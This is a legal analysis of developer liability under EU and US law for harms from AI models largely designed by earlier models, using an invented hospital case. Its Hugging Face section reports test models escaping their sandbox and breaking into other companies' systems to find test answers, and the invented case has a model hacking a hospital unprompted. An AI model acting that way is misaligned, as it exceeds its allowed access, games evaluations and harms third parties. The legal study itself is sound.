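# Liability for harms from capabilities produced by AI-automated research and development

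## AI-automated research and the defences at issue

In AI-automated research and development, AI models do most of the work of building new AI models, with varying degrees of human supervision. A model's developer is the company that trains and controls it. A successor model is one for which an earlier model did a substantial part of the work on the design, training data, training or testing.

Courts have long had to decide what a manufacturer owes for a danger that nobody knew about when the product went on sale. The people who designed the product are usually best placed to discover such a danger. But when an AI model does most of the work of designing its successor, the developer's staff may know little about how the successor was developed, and the developer may defend a claim by arguing that nobody could have known what the successor would do.

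### How one model helps to build the next

A language model starts as a large network of numbers whose values are not yet useful. In pretraining, software adjusts the numbers until the network predicts text well. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards the better attempts. Developers improve both stages by trial and error. They think of a change, such as a different mix of data or a new way of scoring, write the code to try it, run a small experiment and compare the result with the old method. Changes that work go into the large training run that produces the next model. Finally, developers test what the new model can do and whether it is safe to release.

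An existing model can do any of these steps as an agent, meaning that software lets it issue commands, read the results and continue for hours without new instructions. One agent proposes an experiment and writes the training code. Others generate practice problems and example answers for the new model and filter out the bad ones, or run the tests and write up the scores. People set the goal and approve a summary at the end.

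The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a trial at Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, in which nine agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. Anthropic also tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Choosing the next step is the part of research that looks most like judgement, and Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web. Human review of code has meanwhile become the bottleneck.

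IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of data that Anthropic released in September, gives some figures on how much people see of what the company's agents do. One monitoring system checks agents' actions before they take effect. In August 2026 it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviews completed actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer check. The 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. The rest may hold nothing of interest, but a company that works this way has far more written observations about its models than its staff read, and a court may have to decide whether the company "knew" what the unread ones contained.

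### How far automation has gone

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a company delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. It also states that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people. Anthropic has since tried to measure this share. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power.

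For the first of these, IT之家 reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026. Claude studied how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated the degree of automation on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement to no human involvement. One step below the top, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. By this measure, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated as collaboration or higher, and none was fully autonomous.

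A model's rating of its own contribution is imperfect evidence. But the rise since February is harder to dismiss than the level, if the same grader judged both months.

The share of code written by AI is a cruder measure. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged into its software in May 2026, and its October securities filing put the share of code contributions above 90% for September. The Decoder notes that lines of code overstate productivity. They are also weak evidence of who decided what the code should do.

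METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is a non-profit organisation in California that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models.

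The public part of the case rests on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the difference between 1.9 and 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how capable its older models were, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

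METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and calls that judgement substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power that goes into training models) did not explain the change. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that researchers also need compute for their experiments. A company whose researchers have ideas faster has good reason to buy more machines to test them, and part of the gain then comes from the machines. Tadepalli works with a model in which

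software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Under that formula, ten times the labour with the same machines yields about 3.5 times the progress, while ten times as much of both yields ten times the progress. When Tadepalli counts the added compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. That lower share partly reflects a choice about how to count the compute, since AI would be the reason for buying the machines.

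Neither figure would decide a lawsuit, because a court would want to know who did the work on a particular model and who looked at the results. A developer could also hand most of its research to agents without going any faster. Globaia summarises a finding that would be more useful to a court, that most of Anthropic's gain comes from people working with AI assistance. AI working alone does not yet produce major advances in the most important parts of training, although researchers see early signs of this.

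Speed does affect supervision, however. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that doubling overall progress takes a far larger gain in researchers' labour, perhaps tenfold, because labour is only one input and new ideas get harder to find. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelvefold. If a researcher with agents now does ten days' work in a day, there is much less time to read each piece.

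### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's text, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Cotra reports that the redacted passages include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause of the continuing acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Outsiders can therefore learn that the evidence exists and what METR concluded from it, but they cannot check the evidence themselves.

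Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how a public statement can differ from the private assessment behind it. The published version put the effect of AI on the company's research at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

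No one was hurt in that episode, and the published and private versions differ only subtly. Such differences could still matter a good deal in a lawsuit, because an injured person would start with the published version, while the best evidence of what the developer knew or could have found out would be in the private one.

### The legal terms

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm to someone else. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that US law imposes a general duty of care towards everyone an activity foreseeably puts at risk, even without a contract. AI developers already owe that duty. A developer that took reasonable care is not negligent, even if the accident is severe.

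Under strict liability, having taken care is not a defence. A company that stores explosives in a populated area may have to pay for an explosion even if it took every sensible precaution. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that US product liability, though lawyers often call it strict, mixes strict rules with others that come close to negligence. A product liability claim may also require proof of a defect.

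A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires. Under EU law, the standard is the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that legislation requires. US courts generally distinguish manufacturing errors, unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. A model can run exactly as its training shaped it and still be defective, just as a car built exactly to its design can be defective because the design is unsafe.

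A defence is a reason why a defendant should pay less, or nothing, even though the injured person (the claimant) has proved everything the claim requires. For example, a developer raises a defence if it accepts that its model was defective and caused the harm but argues that no one could have discovered the defect. If it argues instead that its model did not cause the harm, it is denying the claim.

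The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence leaves a point undecided. In most US civil cases, the party with the burden must show that its version is more likely than not to be true. Claimants generally have to prove their claims and defendants their defences, so it matters a great deal whether the law treats "nobody could have known" as a defence. If it does, the developer has to prove it, and missing or unread records count against the developer. If the claimant instead has to prove that someone could have known, the same gap in the records may defeat the claim.

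### Does "nobody could have known" excuse the developer?

The defence takes three legal forms. In the EU, the development-risk defence excuses a manufacturer who proves that objective scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In US product cases, the state-of-the-art argument is that the product was as safe, or its risk as well understood, as knowledge and technology then allowed. In US negligence cases, the developer denies that the harm was foreseeable, arguing that a reasonable person in its position would not have anticipated harm of that kind.

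There is a reasonable case for excusing the developer. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that negligence is traditionally limited to foreseeable harm because it would be unfair to hold people liable for freak accidents that no one could have predicted. The threat of damages also cannot lead a company to run a test that nobody yet knows how to design.

Abungu nevertheless thinks that AI developers should not benefit much from this reasoning. He attributes the opacity of modern AI to developers' choices. They prefer performance to interpretability (the ability to see why a model does what it does), and they give up direct control so that agents can work alone. He argues that it would be inequitable for them to escape liability by pointing to unpredictability that they engineered. He is writing about agents that injure people, but his argument extends fairly naturally to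 agents that do research. Developers also choose to delegate the design of a model, and they choose how much of the agents' output a person will read. However, the argument does not establish that a different choice would have revealed the particular danger.

The word "nobody" is also ambiguous. It may mean that no employee knew, that no expert anywhere could have found out, or that no person knew even though a model had already written the answer down. The third case could hardly arise before models did research.

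### The hospital case

The following case is invented. The developer, its two models and the hospital do not exist.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before release | Model 1 designs most of the training of Model 2. The developer's staff approve summaries of the work. |
| 1 March 2027 | The developer releases Model 2 in the EU and the US. |
| 1 May 2027 | A Model 1 agent records in a log that Model 2 can find and exploit flaws in computer networks unaided. Nobody reads the log. |
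| 1 July 2027 | Model 2, working for a customer, disables a hospital's systems. Patients suffer injuries. |

Nobody at the developer designed this ability or tested for it. It is unclear from the facts whether a test before 1 March would have revealed it, and the two sides would dispute that point most. The log entry was made after the release and two months before the injuries. It does not prove what anyone could have known at release, but it shows that the company had a written warning while there was still time to act.

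Model 1's role goes somewhat beyond what METR found at Anthropic in October 2026, where AI mostly assisted. Lawyers have considered this kind of accident for some time. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a user telling a model to make money and the model hacking into bank accounts to do it. They thought it at least arguable that the developer could have foreseen the possibility, even though neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted the hacking.

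In a variant of the hospital case, the same harm happens on 1 February 2027, a month before release, while the developer is using Model 2 internally. No customer has the model, and the Model 1 agent has not yet written its log entry.

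## Deciding which liability rules reach the harm

The developer in the hospital case needs a defence only if someone has a claim against it. A claim depends on whether Model 2 counts as a product, how the model first came into use, who suffered the loss and what kind of loss it was. EU and US law treat these points differently, but under either, the answers can change if the harm happens before release.

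### Products and manufacturers in EU law

EU law makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. The 1985 Directive left unclear whether software counted as a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) resolves this in Article 4, which lists software as a product along with electricity and raw materials.

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the version prepared for signature, has a preamble that explains its articles and gives AI systems as an example of software. It makes no difference whether the software is on the customer's device or the customer reaches it over the internet. This matters because most customers never receive a copy of a large model and instead send requests to the developer's servers.

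Information is not a product, and the preamble counts e-books and "the mere source code of software" as information. A developer might argue that a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are also information because they are only a file until a computer runs them. That argument looks weak when the developer runs the model for paying customers, because the preamble addresses software that causes damage when it runs. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is also exempt. A company that gives its weights away to attract business would probably struggle to use this exemption, because free supply can still be commercial.

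A manufacturer is a person or legal entity, such as a company, that develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or sells it under its own name. The manufacturer of Model 2 is therefore its developer, not Model 1, however much of the design Model 1 did. If another company builds Model 2 into its own product, the 2024 Directive can make that company liable for the whole product and the developer liable for a defective component. When the developer is based outside the EU, an importer or authorised representative may also be liable, which gives an injured person someone closer to sue.

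Article 4(10)(c) defines "manufacturer" to include a person who develops a product for their own use, a category that the 1985 Directive lacked. This could cover a developer that builds a model and uses it to carry out the developer's own research. But a manufacturer is liable only if the product has entered the market or come into use in the EU.

### Release and internal use

A company places a product on the market when it first supplies it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Model 2 meets that test on 1 March 2027, when the developer releases it there.

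For the February variant, the patients would have to rely on "putting into service". Under the 2024 Directive, this happens when someone first uses a product commercially in the Union and nobody has yet placed it on the market there. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

Internal use seems commercial enough to meet the definition, which requires neither payment nor a customer, because a company that uses a model to build its next product is doing business. The preamble gives lifts, machinery and medical devices as examples of products that may go into service without first going on the market. A developer could reply that running an unfinished model is part of making it, not a use of it. That argument is stronger for a safety test than for a model that has been writing the company's code for months.

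The harder condition is that the first use must be in the Union. If the developer's engineers in Dublin first use Model 2 there, the condition is probably met. But if staff in San Francisco run it on servers in Texas and it disables a hospital in Munich, the patients would have to argue that the developer used the model in Munich because the model acted there. The more natural reading is that the developer used it in the United States and the damage happened in Germany. No court has applied the definition to such facts, since the new rules do not take effect until 9 December 2026. If courts adopt the more natural reading, a developer can avoid these rules for its internal use by locating that use outside the Union.

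### Which losses count

Only natural persons can claim under the 2024 Directive, and only for some kinds of damage. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless it is used exclusively for professional purposes; and the destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses professionally. Claimants do not need to have bought the product or agreed to anything, so a patient who has never heard of Model 2 can claim on the same basis as its users.

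Under the preamble, owners can claim for damage to a laptop they use for both work and leisure, but not for damage to files they use for both. The rules also exclude data leaks, although data protection law may provide compensation for those. Pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not result from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property, is excluded too. Injured patients can claim lost earnings and medical costs, but a patient whose operation the hospital postpones, with no effect on health, could not claim for a wasted train fare.

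The hospital gets nothing under these rules if it is a company or a public body. Its insurers may have more success with the patients' claims than with the hospital's, because anyone who legally takes over an injured person's right can enforce it. A health insurer that has paid for a patient's treatment could sue the developer on that basis.

### The start date and national law

As first published, the 2024 Directive applied to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 Directive continued to govern products from before that date. Neither would have covered a product released on 9 December itself. A correction published on 7 May 2026 changed the 2024 Directive's wording to "after 8 December 2026", and the consolidated text includes this change.

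AI developers often use a model internally for some time before releasing it, which creates a smaller difficulty. If a developer first used a model in an EU office in November 2026 and released it in January 2027, the model came into service under the old rules and reached the market under the new ones. Read literally, both Directives apply, and the text does not resolve the overlap. For an injury to a customer or bystander after release, the release date seems the better choice because the release exposed them to the model.

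Directives also need national laws to implement them, and one private party generally cannot sue another based on a directive alone. Member States may not offer more or less protection than the 2024 Directive does, except where it allows them to, so their laws should be very similar.

Germany, for example, kept to the timetable. The law firm CMS describes the justice ministry's draft of September 2025 as essentially a one-to-one transposition. The government bill, which the Bundestag published, replaces the Product Liability Act of 1989 with a new act. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced the vote for 8 October 2026, and a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirms that parliament passed the law that week. The new law covers apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December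 (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

Austria is late in implementing the 2024 Directive. Its public consultation ended on 12 November, but the government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Until Austria implements the Directive, its courts will have to read existing law in line with it as far as the wording permits. Someone who loses compensation because of the delay may have a claim against the Austrian state. The hospital case happens in 2027, so the delay could still matter if the hospital were in Vienna.

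### Fault claims and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A loss that the 2024 Directive does not cover may still support a claim under a country's ordinary law of fault, its counterpart to negligence. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, was meant to make such claims easier. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. It would not have removed the need to prove fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

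The European Parliament debated the subject again in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main regulation of AI systems. The Act, parts of which are not yet in force, mostly sets duties for companies and penalties for breaking them, so it does not by itself compensate a patient. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed debate to recent incidents, including harm during testing and before commercial deployment.

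For now the claimant depends on national rules, which vary. Section 823 of the German Civil Code protects life, health and property against careless harm but generally not purely financial interests. A Munich hospital could therefore seek the cost of damaged equipment, and the income it lost as a result, if it proved that the developer was careless. If its computers were unavailable for a day but undamaged, it would find it harder to recover its losses. EU rules on cross-border disputes generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, so the hospital could usually rely on German fault law against a Californian developer.

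### Whether a model is a product in US law

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, and no general statute makes software a product. Many courts start from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the case law. It defines a product as tangible personal property, and extends the term to other things when people distribute and use them in a similar enough way.

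The leading decision on AI so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had ruled on whether the app was a product.

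The judge was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, and other courts are free to disagree. Her distinction still helps the patients, because they object to what Model 2 did to a computer network, and breaking into a network is hard to describe as an idea or an expression. In 2023, the federal judge handling the mass litigation over social media and teenagers had taken a similar approach, asking separately whether each feature resembled a product. Under that approach, Model 2's ability to act on other people's systems might be a product even if its conversation were not.

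The developer would probably argue that its customers buy a service, since they pay for work done on its servers. EU law has ruled out that argument, but it remains available in the US. If it succeeded there, the patients would lose their strict product liability claims but could still sue for negligence, which also applies to services.

### Customers and bystanders

A customer usually has a contract with the developer, which may give the customer rights but may also cap damages or send disputes to arbitration. The patients did not agree to the contract, so those terms do not bind them.

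Early versions of strict product liability were written in terms of users and consumers, so bystanders did not always have a claim. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the Supreme Court of California extended the rule to people in another car who were injured by a defective vehicle. The court reasoned that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers because they have no chance to inspect the product or choose another, an argument that also fits hospital patients well.

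A bystander who suffers only financial loss may be unable to recover in negligence. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian user who asked an agent to get into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else, who was also a bystander but had no injury or damaged property to claim for. The same obstacle can block claims for large losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near a leaking gas store lost customers when residents moved away, and the Supreme Court of California held that they could not recover purely economic losses in negligence. A hospital that had to turn patients away because its network was down would have to show that its systems were damaged, or find an exception to that rule.

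A strict product liability claim also requires a sale or other commercial distribution. A model that has never left the company has had neither, so the February patients would probably have no such claim. US law has no clear equivalent of putting a product into service for one's own use.

### The Hugging Face incident

An accident of this kind happened in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it had been testing several models' hacking skills internally, with some safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. One model was a research prototype that it never intended to release. The models left the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. They also got into four accounts on other companies' services, and no one had told them to do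 any of this.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the models and datasets it publishes. On 16 July it was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) mentions that Anthropic soon afterwards disclosed that its models had accessed three organisations' systems without authorisation during similar evaluations.

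If the same thing happened to a European company in 2027, the company could not claim under the 2024 Directive, which compensates only natural persons. Its individual customers could not claim under it for a leak either, unless the intruder destroyed or corrupted their private data. The company could sue under national fault law, but staff time and investigators' fees look much like pure economic loss.

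US negligence law has a similar limit, so a victim would also look to anti-hacking statutes. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue for damages, but it was written for human intruders. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that the Act requires intent and that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Cohen and colleagues treat the company's exposure as an open question. The Act also rules out civil claims for negligent software design, which is close to what a victim would most naturally allege.

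Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September 2026 under the state's laws on unfair competition and computer access (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the intrusion "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The group is trying to establish a human state of mind, which the models cannot supply. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

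The group wants a court order restricting OpenAI's conduct. Even if the group wins, Hugging Face will not receive damages. Hugging Face's chief executive has chosen not to sue and asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power instead, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

Lotz notes that a 2025 California law stops defendants such as OpenAI from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. The law does not create new claims, and defendants may still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

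### Both versions of the hospital case

The answer for the hospital case depends on where the hospital is, so the table covers one in Munich and one in California. It gives the answers for a claimant who can prove everything else, such as a defect or carelessness.

| Harm | Patients' injuries | The hospital's own losses |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027, Munich | Strict claim under the new German act; fault claim as well | Fault claim only, mainly for damaged property |
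| July 2027, California | Strict claim if the court treats Model 2 as a product; negligence claim as well | Same claims for damaged property; little prospect for lost income alone |
| February 2027, Munich | Strict claim if the developer first used Model 2 in the EU; otherwise probably a fault claim only | Fault claim only, mainly for damaged property |
| February 2027, California | Negligence claim; probably no strict product claim | Negligence claim for damaged property; little prospect for lost income alone |

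The patients might also sue the hospital, for example over poor security or missing backups. Experts cited in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* think US claimants may be able to sue the breached company or the company that deployed the agent, as well as the one that created it. Under the 2024 Directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. The Munich patients could therefore recover in full from the developer in July even if the hospital's security was bad.

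The California hospital could also bring a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which specifically covers intrusions that interfere with medical care or cause physical injury. The hospital would easily meet that condition, but it would still have to prove intent. The developer was running Model 2 itself in February but on a customer's behalf in July, which makes it even harder to show that anyone at the developer meant to enter the hospital's network.

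The type of claim also determines how the developer can argue that nobody could have known of the risk. If the Munich patients have a strict claim, the developer must prove the development-risk defence. If they have only a fault claim, as they probably would when the developer first used Model 2 in Texas, the developer needs no such defence, and the patients must show that it was careless. Much of that dispute will be about what the developer could have foreseen in February, before the Model 1 agent had written anything in the log.

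## Testing the EU development-risk defence

Even under strict liability, the Munich patients have to prove their injuries, a defect in Model 2 and the causal link between them. The developer needs the development-risk defence, which EU law has offered manufacturers since 1985, only if the patients prove all three. National courts have applied the defence in different ways, and the 2024 Directive changes the period it covers, though the change is not entirely clear.

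### From thalidomide to the 1985 compromise

Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1957 as an over-the-counter sedative, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea. The drug caused malformations in about 4,000 babies. In *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, Izquierdo Grau traces the defence to this disaster and writes that the company had sold the drug without testing it on animals or humans.

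The scandal prompted talks on common European rules in 1969 or 1970, according to an English judgment reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*. The European Commission's 1976 draft would have made manufacturers liable even for defects that science could not yet detect. In 1979 the European Parliament proposed to exempt a manufacturer that could prove the defect had been undetectable. Governments disagreed, so the 1985 Directive created the defence in Article 7(e) but let each country remove it under Article 15. The 2024 Directive keeps a narrower version of that option.

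Thalidomide's manufacturer might not have qualified for the development-risk defence. If trials would have revealed the danger, it was discoverable, even though nobody had discovered it. An AI developer might likewise fail to qualify if a test it never ran would have revealed the danger.

### What the manufacturer has to prove

The leading account of the test comes from the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). Under the British statute, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission argued that this turned strict liability into negligence, because a company could escape liability by showing that it had taken its industry's usual precautions. The Court dismissed the case because no British court had yet interpreted the statute that way, and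 the statute required courts to follow the Directive.

The Court confirmed that the manufacturer must prove the defence, so unclear evidence about whether anyone could have discovered Model 2's defect would favour the patients. Under the 2024 Directive, the patients can also ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence once their claim looks plausible. If the developer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, which the patients would otherwise have to prove, and the developer still has to prove the defence.

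Under the 1985 Directive, the relevant date is when the manufacturer put the product into circulation, which for Model 2 would be 1 March 2027. Later discoveries do not defeat the defence by themselves, but they can be good evidence that the defect was already discoverable on that date. If a method revealed the defect in May and the same method was available in February, it would probably have worked in February too.

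The law presumes that the manufacturer was aware of the most advanced knowledge in any field, regardless of what it actually knew or what companies in its industry usually check. A start-up with two safety researchers therefore has to meet the same standard as Anthropic. Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who gave the Court an independent opinion before it ruled, thought that a single expert's warning could make a risk foreseeable even if most specialists disagreed.

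However, the knowledge must have been accessible. Tesauro compared research by an American university, published in English in an international journal, with similar research by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a journal that did not circulate outside the region. He thought it unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know of the Manchurian research. The Court adopted the accessibility requirement without defining it, and left national courts to resolve the difficulties. Izquierdo Grau notes that machine translation has since made it harder for manufacturers to plead such ignorance. Neither Tesauro nor the Court had to consider knowledge recorded only by a machine.

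Finally, the manufacturer has to prove that this knowledge did not make it possible to discover the defect. In *Abouzaid v Mothercare* (2000), an elastic strap on a baby's sleeping bag sprang back, and its buckle hit a boy in the eye. The company had no record of similar accidents. The English Court of Appeal still rejected the defence, because a simple test would have shown what the strap could do, and devising that test required no scientific advance.

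The developer of Model 2 therefore cannot rely on nobody having tested whether the model could break into networks. The developer must prove that the tests possible at the time would have missed the defect. That will be difficult if the defect is simply the ability to break in, since OpenAI was already testing its models' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But the developer could define the defect more narrowly, arguing that many models can break into a network when told to, and that Model 2 was unsafe because it did so unprompted during ordinary work. A test of hacking skill may not reveal that tendency, particularly if it appears only in rare circumstances. The success of the defence could therefore depend on how the court describes the defect.

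### Known risks and undetectable items

A manufacturer may know that a few of its products are dangerous but have no way to tell which ones. Courts in Germany, the Netherlands and England have disagreed on whether the defence covers this situation.

The German case concerned a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. The factory carried out seven inspections and used the latest technology, but missed the crack. In 1995 the Federal Court of Justice held that the bottle was defective, since consumers expect a bottle to be free of even microscopic damage that could make it explode. It also rejected the defence, because the danger of bottles exploding was well known and, in the court's view, the defence did not cover isolated manufacturing faults.

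The Dutch case had the opposite outcome. A patient named Scholten received blood containing HIV from a donor who had caught the virus too recently for screening to detect it. Sanquin, the blood service, put the chance of such an infection at one in a million. In 1999 an Amsterdam court agreed with Scholten that the blood was defective, because the public was entitled to expect blood free of HIV. But it accepted the defence, so the claim failed.

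In *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), the Queen's Bench Division heard the claims of 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions or blood products. Specialists had known since at least the 1970s that some donated blood carried the infection, and estimated the share in the United Kingdom at 1% to 3%. For much of the period, they had no test that could identify the infected donations. Mr Justice Burton rejected the development-risk defence. He held that once a type of defect is known, the defence is unavailable even if the producer cannot find the defect in a particular item. Otherwise, he reasoned, a producer could keep supplying a product with a known danger without compensating the people it injured. A product with an unknown problem might qualify for the defence, but only until the problem became known.

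Burton also found, in case his interpretation was wrong, that the infection became discoverable in individual donations on 1 March 1990. The claims covered infections from 1 March 1988, so under the Dutch approach the patients infected in the first two years would probably have lost.

The Dutch interpretation is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, since the claimant's injury came from one donation and nobody could find the defect in it. Burton's fits better with the purpose of strict liability, because a producer that knows a certain share of its products will hurt people can insure against the cost or include it in the price. The European Court of Justice has not settled the disagreement. A Munich court would start with the German case law, and since the United Kingdom has left the EU, Burton's judgment would be persuasive but not binding.

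Model 2's dangerous ability resembles a design defect more than the flaw in the cracked bottle, because a developer normally serves the same weights to every customer and the ability is therefore present throughout the product. The defence is thus available in principle, even in Germany. But when the Federal Court of Justice returned to the subject in 2009, in a case about car airbags that went off without a crash, it considered whether anyone could have discovered the general risk of the chosen design, rather than the specific fault.

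The outcome would then depend on how generally a court describes the risk. The patients would argue that large models are known to acquire abilities nobody intended, and that the Hugging Face incident showed some models would break into other companies' networks. The developer would answer that this description is too broad, because every drug company knows that new drugs may have unknown side effects, and if that knowledge were enough to defeat the defence, nobody could ever use it.

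The developer has a point about such broad statements, because a risk should be specific enough for a manufacturer to guard or insure against it, as hepatitis in donated blood was. By 2027, however, unauthorised intrusion by AI agents is a fairly specific risk with documented examples, so the developer would probably lose under the German and English approaches. It would have a better chance if Model 2 had caused a kind of harm that no earlier model had come close to causing.

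### Article 11 of the 2024 Directive

Two defences in the 2024 Directive could matter to a developer whose model turns out to be dangerous. Article 11(1)(c) excuses a manufacturer that proves the defect probably did not exist at release or arose later. Article 11(1)(e) contains the development-risk defence.

The European Union has largely closed the first of these for software. Under Article 11(2), a manufacturer cannot argue that the defect arose later if the cause was software, an update, a substantial modification or the lack of an update necessary for safety, provided that the cause was within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates, directly or through someone else, counts as control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers clearly has that ability. If a change it makes in June renders the model dangerous, the developer cannot escape liability by proving that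 the model was safe in March.

Article 11(2) makes an exception only to point (c), so the development-risk defence in point (e) is still available. This seems deliberate, because Article 18 separately sets out how far countries may exclude that defence. Model 2's developer would have little use for point (c) anyway. The dangerous ability came from training, which ended before release, so the defect already existed on 1 March.

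Izquierdo Grau takes the stricter view that a manufacturer cannot use the development-risk defence at all while it still controls the product. He was writing about the Commission's 2022 proposal, but its wording on this point was close to the final text. His reasoning is persuasive for a defect that the manufacturer introduces with an update. It is harder to reconcile with the defence's express reference to the period of the manufacturer's control, which would have no purpose if the defence were never available then.

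Parziale (2025), in *AI-powered Medical Devices and the Development Risk Defense*, considers a medical device that works safely at first and then learns to give bad advice. He argues that the defence covers only defects present from the start. To use it, the manufacturer would have to prove that its product had always been defective, which he calls an odd incentive in a field where regulation requires products to be safe from the outset. He adds that the defence gives the manufacturer a reason not to do research that would make such defects discoverable.

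### Release date or period of control

Under the 1985 Directive, the state of knowledge mattered at only one date. Article 11(1)(e) of the 2024 Directive refers to the state of knowledge at release "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Courts could read this "or" in two ways.

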